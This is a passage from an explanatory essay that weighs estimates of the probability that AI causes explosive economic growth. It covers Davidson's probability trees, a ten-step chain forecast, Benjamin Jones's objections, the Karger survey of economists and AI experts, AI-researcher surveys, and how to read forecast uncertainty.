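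The simplest version, as Epoch AI explains in a guide to the method, treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule for such cases adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed record. After 64 years without AGI, this gives one success in 66 trials, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66. The chance of AGI within the next 16 years is about 20%.

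Laplace's rule has an absurd consequence here. With one success in two imaginary trials, the chance of AGI in the very first year of research would have been one half. Davidson therefore lets the number of imaginary trials vary. If there are X of them, including one success, the first year's chance is 1/X, and after n failed years

chance of success in the next year = 1 ÷ (X + n)

He chooses X by comparing AGI with other technologies, such as ambitious but feasible ones that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He prefers values between 100 and 1,000, with 300 in the middle. The table shows his results for 2036, along with results for 2100 calculated using the same formula.

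| Chance in the first year | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 55% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 33% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 18% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 7% |

Calendar years may be the wrong unit, because research has become much more intense since 1956. Davidson also tries versions in which a trial is a fixed percentage increase in total research effort or in the computing power used to develop AI. Both have grown fast, so the coming decades contain many such trials, and his estimates for 2036 rise by a factor of two to four. For his central estimate, he relied on intuition to assign starting weights of 30% to each of the three units and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. This gives a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with low and high estimates of 5% and 35% for 2100.

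An obvious objection is that research is not a series of coin tosses. Davidson replies that one can use the formula without believing that it is, because the formula is just a convenient way to spread one's belief over the total effort AGI might take. That seems right, but X still depends on a judgement about which past technologies resemble AGI, and X affects the answer more than anything else.

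The method also deliberately ignores how capable AI systems have become. The 20% is a starting point, and it needs updating on several years of evidence that Davidson did not have in 2021. It is therefore a weak reason to reject a higher estimate that takes such evidence into account.

### How Davidson gets from 10% to 30%

In an appendix to his main report, Davidson gives a best guess of about 30% and shows how he reached it. He uses a slightly different event there, in which income per person grows by more than 30% a year for over ten years, starting before 2100.

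His calculation is a probability tree, which splits an event into steps and routes, multiplies the probabilities along each route and adds up the routes. The first step is the arrival by 2080 of a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely. He chose 2080 to leave time for growth to speed up. He combines three sources:

| Source | Probability by 2080 | Weight |
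|---|---|---|
| Cotra's framework, with his own adjustments | 50% | 0.70 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 45% | 0.15 |
| His analogy-based method | 15% | 0.15 |

The weighted average is 44%, which he rounds to 45%. Cotra's own best guess for 2080 was 70%, so his adjustments make a large difference.

Davidson next estimates the probability that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth. He puts about 80% weight on theories in which new ideas drive growth, and these imply that it would. Several other theories agree, so he raises the figure to 90%, then lowers it to 80% in case none of the theories holds in an economy where machines can replace people entirely. He also gives a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck prevents explosive growth anyway, which leaves a 60% chance (0.8 × 0.75) that such AI would cause it.

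He also allows a 2% chance of explosive growth without the virtual worker, perhaps through brain emulation (running a copy of a human mind on a computer) or radical biotechnology. The total is 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.28, or about 30%.

Davidson does not claim much precision for this estimate, and writes that on a different day he might have said 15% or 60%. He also says that if he had estimated the 0.6 without splitting it, he would have said about 0.75, which would raise the total to 35%. It isn't obvious which estimate is more trustworthy. Splitting a question makes people consider obstacles they would otherwise forget, but it also gives them more chances to be cautious.

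### A worked tree for one in four

A simpler tree can produce the one-in-four estimate. The numbers are an illustration and nobody's forecast, Davidson's included:

- AI that can replace most human labour arrives by 2100: 0.6
- explosive growth follows by 2100, given such AI: 0.4
- explosive growth happens by some other route, without such AI: 0.025

The AI route contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The other routes contribute 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.01, where 0.4 is now the chance that such AI does not arrive. The sum is 0.25.

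The table below varies the two main inputs and keeps the chance of another route at 0.025.

| Chance of such AI by 2100 | Growth given AI: 0.1 | Growth given AI: 0.4 | Growth given AI: 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 7% | 25% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 8.5% | 32.5% | 64.5% |

The first and last rows use roughly the two forecasts that Davidson cites for human-level AI by 2100. Moving from his analogy-based figure to Cotra's triples the answer if the chance of explosive growth given AI stays at 0.4. Disagreement about that chance matters at least as much. Two people who both put the probability of AI at 0.6 could reasonably arrive at answers of 7% and 49%.

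The dates also matter, because AI that arrives in 2099 can hardly cause explosive growth by 2100. Davidson deals with this by asking about AI in 2080. In the simpler tree, the 0.4 has to account for the chance that AI arrives too late, so it must be lower than the chance that such AI *ever* causes explosive growth.

### Errors in probability trees

A tree gives the wrong answer if one step already includes another. This can happen with Cotra's 80%, which Davidson describes in one place as the probability of AI that causes very fast growth and in another as the probability of human-level AI. If the 80% is for human-level AI, it is correct to multiply it by 0.4 for the growth step, which gives 0.32. If it already includes the growth, the answer is close to 0.8, or somewhat lower because the threshold for explosive growth is at the top of Cotra's 20–30% range.

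Forecasters can also leave out routes to explosive growth. In the tree that gives one in four, the routes other than the main one supply only one of the 25 percentage points, but their share grows as the main route becomes less likely. If the probability of AI were 0.2 and the chance of another route were 0.1, which Davidson regards as the top of the reasonable range, the other routes would supply half of the 16% total. A less obvious route to overlook is one in which AI cannot replace most labour but still speeds up automation enough for growth to explode.

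Dependence between steps is harder to handle. Erdil and Besiroglu give a range of probabilities for each of their nine objections to explosive growth, but the objections overlap, so multiplying the chances that each one fails would understate the chance that they all fail. For example, a government that restricts AI also delays automation, and AI that people can't rely on would invite restrictions. If the objections were independent, the chance that all nine fail would be 57% at the low ends of the ranges and 9% at the high ends. If they overlapped completely, so that the less likely ones applied only when the most likely one did, it would be 90% and 67%.

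So the same nine estimates are compatible with any probability from 9% to 90%. Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds that automation and explosive growth will both happen, which suggests that they think the objections overlap a lot. If the objections were independent, a 50% chance of both would require AI to be almost 90% certain to arrive, even using the low ends of all nine ranges.

### A chain of ten steps

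Long chains make these problems worse. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the probability of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. They interpret the contest's definition strictly, requiring that AI, including robots, already do nearly all valuable work, on a large scale and for less than $25 an hour.

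| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
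| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The five technical steps alone bring it down to about 1%.

None of the estimates looks extreme except perhaps the 16%, yet the product is tiny. Ten steps with a probability of 58% each would give 0.4%. At 79% each, the product would be 10%, and at 93% it would be 50%. A forecaster who slightly underestimates every step will therefore greatly underestimate the product, and people can rarely estimate probabilities precisely enough to tell 79% from 93%.

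Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give low odds, and they consider two ways their method might be unfair. It might overlook parallel routes. They answer that their steps are generic and assume no particular algorithm or timetable, and that their only firm technical commitment is to AI running on conventional transistors made in expensive factories. They might also have estimated each step under today's conditions instead of assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. They reply that, in a world where AGI is close, they expect chip factories to be built much faster and the risks of war and regulation to be higher.

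These replies answer part of the criticism. The assumption of success does raise some of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates and lower others, as it should. But two of the steps depend heavily on how much computing AGI needs, which is uncertain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the human brain as a guide and estimate 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. The estimate behind Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 digital worker is 10^15, at least 100,000 times lower. If the lower figure is right, running costs and chip production might no longer be obstacles. Setting both steps to 100% and leaving the other eight unchanged raises the product from 0.4% to more than 5%.

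Very little of this applies to 2100. The chain counts wars, regulation and slow construction as failures if they delay AI past 2043, even if it arrives in 2050. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves think transformative AGI is "rather likely" by the end of the century, which is compatible with the 0.6 in the tree that gives one in four.

### Allowing for models that are all wrong

A careful forecaster keeps some probability back in case every model in the calculation is wrong. The formula is simple:

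P = w × M + (1 − w) × F

Here w is the chance that the models are roughly right, M is the probability of explosive growth they give, and F is the probability of it if they are all wrong. Choosing F is the difficult part.

It's easy to set F to zero without noticing. When Davidson cuts his 90% to 80% because the theories may fail in a new kind of economy, he treats all of those failures as cases without explosive growth. But the theories might also fail because growth turns out faster than they imply. His choice is therefore cautious, and he would probably agree, since he calls his estimates somewhat conservative at several points.

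History gives a very rough idea of F. In Roodman's data, the growth rate of world output rose tenfold twice between 5000 BCE and about 1900. That is two increases in 69 centuries, or about 3% a century. Counting only the last five of those centuries, which had one increase, gives 20% a century. With M at 25% and w at 0.8, these values of F give totals of 21% and 24%. A forecaster who has already lowered the 0.4 in the tree because of doubts about the models would count those doubts twice by also applying the formula.

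Counting possible outcomes does not help to choose F. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list twenty ways transformative AGI could fail to arrive by 2043 and two ways it could arrive, which would suggest a neutral starting point of 9%. They admit that someone who listed two failures and twenty successes could argue for 91% in the same way.

The reserve matters most when the models give a very low probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the ten-step chain is badly wrong, and that if it is, the probability of explosive growth is 10%, the bottom of the contest judges' range. The overall estimate then rises from 0.4% to 1.4%, with most of the total coming from the reserve. For the same reason, the constant-growth method's near-zero probability can't be a final answer for anyone who isn't almost certain that long-run growth is constant.

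### Benjamin Jones's review

The economist Benjamin Jones, who helped develop the model of weak links in an economy, reviewed Davidson's report and later discussed it with him. (Charles Jones, whose work on automation came up earlier, is a different economist.) Benjamin Jones praised the report's balance but thought 30% growth by 2100 was very unlikely, and much less likely than Davidson did.

Jones objects first to the argument that growth has risen tenfold before and so could do it again. The ratio depends on a very uncertain ancient growth rate. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. He argues that history reliably shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points. Davidson grants that the ratio is fragile and says that he now relies on it less. But he notes that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning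 to dismiss growth of 3%, and would have been wrong. He also suggests counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of world output, which would exclude arbitrarily low ones. So few accelerations are on record that history is consistent with measuring them either as ratios or as percentage-point increases, and the argument is little more than a reason not to dismiss 30% growth at once.

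Jones then calculates that 25 years of 30% growth would make people about a thousand times richer, whereas Americans today are only about a hundred times above the income needed to survive. He adds that aircraft, factories and skills would become obsolete within a few years, and their owners would fight to protect them. Davidson answers that much of the earlier progress supported a larger population instead of raising incomes. He compares ten years of 30% growth with the last hundred years of progress, which is still extreme but easier to imagine. Jones partly agrees, saying that a limited period of 30% growth, such as a decade, is more plausible than sustained growth at that rate. They therefore disagree partly about how long explosive growth must last. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition requires only a single year, so it would be easier to meet than the one Jones was criticizing.

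Davidson also suggests ways the economy could grow without rebuilding everything. AI could supply almost unlimited expert medical, legal and business advice, or guide factory workers through difficult jobs. Jones replies that such services would become cheap and shrink as a share of the economy, and that doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions would resist the change. He estimates that unlimited productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50%. Davidson estimates a fourfold increase, using what he considers a standard assumption about how easily some tasks can substitute for others. Growth of 30% a year would use up Jones's gain in about eighteen months and Davidson's in about five years.

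Jones also doubts that more machines would help with many of the things people want. Self-driving cars save the driver's labour, but more of them will not get anyone across town faster and may cause traffic jams. Faster travel needs new inventions, and inventions often need experiments that take years to build. Davidson replies that AI could do the research, and that one region willing to automate its economy would outgrow the rest or persuade them to follow. He agrees that political resistance could delay this significantly.

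Jones deliberately gave no number. Suppose "very unlikely" meant 5%. To get that from the probability tree that gives one in four, we would have to lower either the chance of explosive growth given AI from 40% to about 7%, or the chance of such AI arriving by 2100 from 60% to about 7%. His arguments mainly concern the chance of explosive growth given AI, though when he wrote he also doubted that machine learning was close to general human abilities.

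## Asking experts

Benjamin Jones explained at length why he thought 30% growth very unlikely, but he gave no probability. An elicitation asks many experts the same questions, and asks for numbers as well as reasons. The survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, is one of the most thorough attempts to do this for AI and growth. Its median forecasts are far below explosive growth. How much they should count against an estimate such as one in four depends on who answered, what the organisers asked and what information they provided.

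### Recruiting the experts

Nobody has a professional record of forecasting explosive growth. Economists know how economies absorb new technology but may misjudge what AI will be able to do, and people who build AI may have the opposite weakness. Karger and colleagues therefore recruited economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers at think tanks, members of the American public and superforecasters. Superforecasters have a verified record of very accurate forecasts, but mostly on geopolitical questions that closed soon enough to score, and no one yet has such a record on questions that take 25 years to close.

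To find economists, the team searched a database of economics papers for authors who write about AI, technology or growth, and ranked them by citations. It added conference speakers and staff of the hundred highest-ranked economics institutions, and it invited every winner of the Nobel Prize in economics. Most candidates needed a doctorate and either 300 citations or a post at one of those institutions.

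The team contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey: 90 economists, 30 people from AI companies and 27 policy researchers. The team then checked their credentials, partly with an AI system that searched the web, and kept 121, including 69 economists. Of those economists, 43 worked on growth and technology, 24 worked on AI, and only two came from the list of famous names.

The completion rate was 3% for experts, 29% for the public and 70% for superforecasters, whom the organisers already knew from earlier projects. It was lowest at AI companies, where about 1.4% of the 2,209 names on the invitation lists (including some duplicates) led to a completed survey.

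The survey took eight hours, which probably put many people off. Experts received $100 an hour for five to ten hours, which is modest pay for a senior engineer at a leading AI company. Superforecasters received $60 an hour, and members of the public received a flat $30 or $40.

### Describing the future to respondents

Economists who disagree about growth may be imagining different kinds of AI. The team wrote three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, to separate disagreement about AI's abilities from disagreement about how those abilities would affect growth.

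In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go wherever human drivers can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Respondents were also asked to judge what AI could do, even if regulation or slow adoption might keep it out of use.

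Each scenario combines several abilities, so it is hard to know what a respondent had in mind. No scenario fits someone who expects brilliant software and clumsy robots. Karger and colleagues report that respondents who departed from the text usually assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. If robots lag, physical work limits output, and the growth models themselves would imply a low forecast for the rapid scenario.

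The scenarios also stop in 2030, while the later growth forecasts are for 2045–2049, so respondents had to decide what AI would do in between. One superforecaster who took part, in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s under both the moderate and rapid scenarios, only a couple of years apart, which would make the two scenarios almost the same by 2050. If another respondent read the rapid scenario as a burst of progress that ends in 2030, the two respondents would be answering different questions about the 2040s.

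The earlier forecasts have a different problem with dates, because they cover growth from 2025 to 2029 while the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. Most of the abilities in the rapid scenario might therefore arrive too late to affect growth in those years.

### Getting numbers and reasons

For each period, respondents gave a median forecast of US growth without any assumption about AI, and another for each scenario. They also gave 10th and 90th percentiles for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario. The growth questions did not ask for the probability of passing a threshold such as 30%, so a respondent who thought such growth 5% likely could say so only in the written reasons.

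Asking directly about 30% growth might have introduced a different bias by making such growth seem more plausible. The organisers could have measured this effect by asking a random half of the respondents the direct question and comparing the two halves' percentiles.

The survey's periods also leave out 2030 to 2044. One economist in the survey, whom Bayesian Investor quotes, argued that AI would raise growth mainly while firms were adopting it. If adoption finished by 2045, growth in the next five years would be much lower than during adoption. A respondent could therefore expect 30% growth in 2038 and still enter 3% for the late 2040s. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's one-year definition, the 2038 forecast would count as explosive growth.

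Respondents also explained their forecasts in writing. The team offered $500 prizes for the best explanations by experts and superforecasters, and $100 prizes for the best by the public. Paying for accuracy was impractical because the last growth period ends in 2049. The prizes instead reward careful argument, which may or may not accompany good forecasting.

The next step is to check that each person's answers fit together. The three scenario probabilities must add up to 100%, and the unconditional forecast should be roughly the average of the conditional ones, weighted by those probabilities. The economists' answers as a group pass this test. They gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, and their median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. The weighted average is

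0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5

This matches their unconditional median of 2.5%. The rule holds exactly for averages and only approximately for medians.

The team invited anyone whose answers failed a check to revise them, but the revisions changed the group results only slightly. Some contradictions remained, which the team found when it fitted a bell curve to each person's percentiles. In one analysis of growth in the late 2040s, it had to discard the answers of 16% of economists and about 40% of the public, because their overall range was too narrow for the probability and range they had given for the rapid scenario. The bell curve may explain some of these contradictions, because it is symmetrical and fits badly when somebody expects ordinary growth with a small chance of something much faster.

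The public's higher failure rate suggests that the questions were too hard for many of them. *Groupthink*, a blog post that a linguist without statistical training drafted with AI assistance, also criticizes the questions as too hard. The scenario question asked people to predict an expert panel's choice instead of saying what they themselves expected. The post is a weak source on the statistics but a reasonable one on how the questions read to a non-specialist.

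### Correcting for who answered

The economists who replied were younger, less experienced and more often European than those on the invitation lists, so Karger and colleagues weighted their answers. A group's weight is its share of the invitation lists divided by its share of the respondents. North Americans made up 55% of the lists and 35% of the respondents, so weighting by region alone would have counted each of their answers about 1.6 times. Europeans made up 41% of the lists and 60% of the respondents, so each of their answers would have counted about 0.7 times. The actual weights also accounted for years of experience, and they lowered the growth forecasts slightly.

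Weights can correct only for traits the organisers measured and chose to include. For example, 37% of the economists who took part had published in one of the five leading economics journals, compared with 56% of those on the lists, and the weights did not adjust for that directly. The most important trait is people's beliefs about AI, which nobody can observe in those who never replied.

If 10% of the invited economists expected explosive growth and 1% of them completed the survey, compared with 4% of the others, they would make up less than 3% of respondents. Weighting by region and experience would not correct this bias unless their views correlated with those factors. Bayesian Investor suspects a similar bias at the AI companies, where the people who expected the least from AI may have been the most willing to spend a working day on a survey. But the bias could also run the other way,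 since economists who think AI is unimportant have little reason to spend eight hours on a survey about it.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer questions every month. In February 2026, 231 of these experts answered a shorter version of the same survey. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, twice the figure in the main survey. Under that scenario, the panel's economists gave a median forecast of 4.0% growth in the late 2040s and its AI experts 6.0%, compared with 3.5% and 5.3% in the main survey.

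A sample with a different mix of people gave only slightly higher growth forecasts. Superforecasters, most of whom replied, also gave forecasts close to the economists'. A low response rate is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between 3.5% and 30%. A moderate bias is still possible, because the same institute ran both surveys and may have missed the same kinds of people twice.

### What the groups forecast

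The table gives each group's average probability for the rapid scenario and its median forecasts of annual US growth. The "AI experts" group combines company staff and policy researchers.

| Group | Chance of rapid scenario | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
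| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All the groups expect faster AI progress to bring faster growth, but every group's median forecast is far below 30%, the threshold for explosive growth. AI experts differ from the others mainly in their forecasts for the late 2040s. Under the rapid scenario, a quarter of them gave a median of 10% or more.

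The economists in the survey are more optimistic than most government and private forecasters. They predict 2.5% growth for 2025–2029, which is higher than eight of the nine forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected. For the late 2040s, the only two comparable forecasts were 1.3% and 1.6%. Growth of 3.5% would be a real change for the United States. Even in the boom from 1951 to 1973, when the population was rising faster, growth averaged about 4%.

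Yet 3.5% is surprisingly low for the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at *most* tasks by 2030, at no greater cost. At the economists' median rates, the US economy in 2050 would be about 40% larger after rapid AI progress than after slow progress. Under the weak-link formula, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, automating 29% of tasks at no cost would raise output by 40% even if the displaced workers did nothing else. If they all moved to the remaining tasks, automating 15% would be enough. The economists must therefore expect firms to leave most of AI's ability unused for twenty years, expect other losses to cancel much of the gain, or think that tasks are even harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes.

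The economists' 3.5% is evidence against one of the two main inputs to the tree that gives one in four, the 40% chance that explosive growth follows once very advanced AI exists. Their 14% chance of such AI by 2030 is consistent with the other input, a 60% chance by 2100.

### The economists' reasons

Economists most often explained the gap by saying that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which raised productivity only decades after they appeared. Some added that firms would first have to spend heavily on computing and data centres, and that this spending would not raise GDP much until productivity rose.

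This is a strong reason to expect little effect by 2029, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when the AI of the rapid scenario would have been available for fifteen years or more. Firms adopted electricity slowly partly because people had to redesign factories and learn new skills. AI that could do most tasks could also do much of the redesigning. Bayesian Investor makes the related point that new companies staffed mostly by AI could displace the old ones without waiting for them to adapt. The history of electricity is little guide to how quickly customers, regulators and courts would let them do so.

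A second set of reasons concerned headwinds such as trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration. The last two would matter less in the rapid scenario than they do now, because AI that replaces workers would make output depend less on the number of people working. Some economists also thought that many people leaving the workforce would hold growth down. That is plausible if they leave jobs AI cannot do, or if the loss of income causes unrest, but it seems unlikely if they leave because AI does their jobs more cheaply.

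Others expected shortages of energy, chips and data centres, which take years to build. *Groupthink* objects that the economists' explanations mix two kinds of obstacle. A trade war reduces growth regardless of AI, whereas a chip shortage limits how much AI anyone can use. Losing one or two percentage points of growth could not prevent explosive growth. A lasting shortage of chips or power could, although Erdil and Besiroglu think that unlikely.

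Karger and colleagues also report that several economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, citing the lack of a precedent. The lack of a precedent is a reasonable starting point for most forecasts, but it is a weaker argument about AI that replaces human labour, since no economy has ever had such AI.

Respondents whose unconditional growth forecasts for 2030 were in the top fifth tended to stress scientific breakthroughs, and expected gains from faster research to outweigh the headwinds. Lower forecasters focused mostly on how existing firms would adopt AI, so the two groups disagree partly about which part of the economy to watch.

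### Anchoring on past growth

People who estimate an unknown quantity tend to anchor, which means they start from a number in front of them and adjust too little. The survey's interface prominently displayed past values of each economic measure, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have stayed too close to them. US growth averaged 2.4% over the five years to 2025, and every group's unconditional median forecast for the following five years was 2.4% or 2.5%.

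Respondents may have forecast that growth would continue much as before because they weighed the evidence, or because they anchored on recent growth. A randomised test could help distinguish these explanations by showing half of the respondents US growth since 1980 and the other half world growth over 10,000 years. If the second group forecast much faster growth, that would suggest the choice of chart influences forecasts that respondents believe come from their own judgement. Without such a test, nobody knows how large this effect is.

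The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks the probability of explosive growth is large, and expects many of the forecasts to prove too cautious by a factor of about ten. The blogger has no record of their answers to the main survey but kept their answers to LEAP, which were a 49% chance of the rapid scenario and a median forecast of 32% annual growth from 2030 to 2050. At that rate, the US economy would be about 260 times as large after twenty years.

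This reasoning matches the models in which money can buy labour. AI workers would act like a rapidly growing population, so output would be limited mainly by how fast robots could be built. Bayesian Investor saw no sign that other participants had considered this, and suspected that some had assumed AI progress would stop soon after 2030. One economist gave "material utopia for all" as the best case and entered 20% growth for it, but admitted that such numbers become somewhat meaningless. A percentile like this is evidence that the respondent imagined a radically different economy, but little evidence of how fast they thought it would grow.

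This account is not typical, because it comes from the superforecaster who gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than any other superforecaster in the survey. Respondents may also have considered the population argument and rejected it without writing that down. Still, the account raises a question that a future survey could ask everyone: if AI can do nearly all the work and firms can copy it cheaply, what limits output? The answers would show whether respondents give low forecasts because they expect a specific bottleneck or because explosive growth has no precedent.

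LEAP gives some evidence on the years between 2030 and 2044, which the main survey did not ask about. According to Bayesian Investor, LEAP's later growth question covered all of 2030 to 2050. If so, an expected boom in the 2030s would have raised the answers, but the medians under the rapid scenario were only 4.0% for economists and 6.0% for AI experts. Most respondents therefore probably did not expect explosive growth in the years between the main survey's two periods.

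### An earlier survey without AI

Davidson discusses a 2018 survey in which Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus asked experts to forecast economic growth over the whole period to 2100, both for the world and for groups of countries. They did this partly because forecasts of climate change depend on how rich the world becomes. The combined forecast for world growth had a mean of 2.1% a year and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

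Davidson accepts that these answers favour steady growth over an explosion, but gives three reasons to discount them. First, the experts did not specialise in forecasts of this length, and they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specialising in it. Second, the questionnaire showed them growth from 1900 to 2000 and included a warm-up question about recent US growth, but did not mention the acceleration over earlier millennia or anything that might restart it, such as advanced AI. Third, the experts could not comment on outcomes they thought less than 10% likely.

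The Karger survey avoids some of these weaknesses because its respondents were economists who study growth or AI, and it described powerful AI to them in detail. Davidson suggested that experts might give explosive growth a higher probability if the questionnaire mentioned a possible cause. When Karger and colleagues asked respondents to assume one, the economists' median rose by only one percentage point. Ignorance of what AI might do therefore cannot be the main reason for economists' low central forecasts.

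The other half of Davidson's suggestion remains untested, because the Karger survey relied on recent US data and its scenarios did not explain how AI might restore the old feedback between output and ideas. The survey also had a milder form of the third weakness, since respondents could give a high 90th percentile for a world of rapid AI progress but could not give estimates for outcomes above that percentile.

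### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers have answered larger surveys, though mostly about technology. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported the views of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The 2023 survey asked about the full automation of human work in two ways.

In one version of the question, respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. In the other version, respondents estimated when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. Respondents were told in both versions to consider when this would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

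An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date forecast for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, yet it is 69 years later. This may be because the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a specific job brings to mind what makes it hard to automate. "Every task" is more abstract, and people may picture a list of test problems.

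Using whichever answer appears in a headline would determine much of the estimate of explosive growth. In the answers about tasks, the chance of AI that can replace human labour reaches 50% in 2047, so it must be above 50% by 2100. In the answers about occupations, it reaches 50% only in 2116, so it must be below 50% by 2100. If a forecaster reads these as 0.8 and 0.45 and uses each in the tree that gives one in four, leaving the other inputs unchanged, the result is about 33% with the question about tasks and 19% with the question about occupations.

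Opinions also change quickly. When the same team asked the same questions in 2022, the forecast dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. A year later, they were 13 and 48 years earlier. Some of that change may reflect real news, since ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, but it shows how loosely people hold such dates.

A few survey questions are more closely related to economic growth. In the first survey in the series, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then asked how likely it was that global technological improvement would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of that point. The median answer was 20%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 5% to 50%.

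This resembles a forecast of explosive growth given advanced AI, but it covers only two years, so 20% is compatible with a much higher probability over several decades. It also concerns technology rather than measured output, which may not grow ten times faster even if technology improves that quickly, because factories, licences or human tasks could hold the economy back. AI researchers have no special knowledge of those obstacles. Their answers are most useful for the first step of a probability tree, the arrival of the technology, and much less useful for predicting what the economy does afterwards.

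### Polls that do not ask for numbers

Many surveys of economists record only whether they agree with a statement. In October 2026 the Financial Times polled 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*, a Spanish reprint of the newspaper's article, reports that 54% said AI would bring significant economic benefits and productivity gains to many or almost all G20 countries over the next decade. Gulf News' *WEF survey* reports that 69% of chief economists polled for the World Economic Forum in August 2026 expected "meaningful productivity gains" from AI.

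Such answers are almost no evidence about explosive growth, because each respondent decides what "significant" or "meaningful" means. The World Bank, whose figures Búsqueda quotes, expects world productivity growth to average about 0.8% a year this decade, down from 1.1% in the 2010s. An economist who expected AI to restore the lost 0.3 percentage points could reasonably call that significant, and so could one who expected growth of 30%.

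Economists who did not say that many G20 countries would gain are not necessarily sceptics. Some might expect explosive growth in the United States and China but little benefit elsewhere. If the share who agreed rose from 54% to 80%, that would show that optimism had spread, but not that anyone expected faster growth than before.

The poll's answers about work are a little more informative. Most respondents expected no large or lasting rise in unemployment, and argued that AI would create new jobs and help countries with shrinking working-age populations. They were probably picturing AI that changes what people do at work. In most models, explosive growth requires AI that can do nearly all the work people do, and the poll included no question about that case.

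## Reading the uncertainty in a published estimate

A numerical forecast is more informative than a vote on whether AI's benefits will be "significant", but readers can easily infer too much from the number. The estimates "25%", "at least 10%", "10% to 50%" and "median 3.5%, with an 80% interval from 1% to 7%" do not all express the same kind of uncertainty about growth.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

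One kind of uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that a single person thinks possible. For example, an economist might give 1% and 7% as the 10th and 90th percentiles for growth.

A published range can also show how much estimates differ between people, and this spread can be narrow even when everyone is very unsure. Half of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a median between 3.0% and 4.5% for US growth in the late 2040s under rapid AI progress. The typical economist's own 80% interval was much wider, at roughly 1% to 7%.

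Karger and colleagues used variance, a standard measure of spread, to compare forecasters' own uncertainty with the disagreement between them. For economists' overall forecasts of growth in the late 2040s, uncertainty accounted for about 80% of the variance and disagreement for 20%. For AI experts, the split was 68% and 32%. These figures probably understate the disagreement, because the calculation treated all growth above 10% as 10%. If 95 of 100 people expected 3% growth and the other five expected 30%, this cap would cut the variance between them from about 35 to about 2.

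People also differ in how unsure they are. The Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists to assign probabilities to ranges of growth and inflation. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, examines the answers from 1982 to 2022. The most confident forecasters' standard deviation for the next year's growth was below 1 percentage point for most of that time, while the least confident forecasters' was often above 2. Confident forecasters tended to stay confident, so a narrow interval may reflect a person's habits as well as the evidence.

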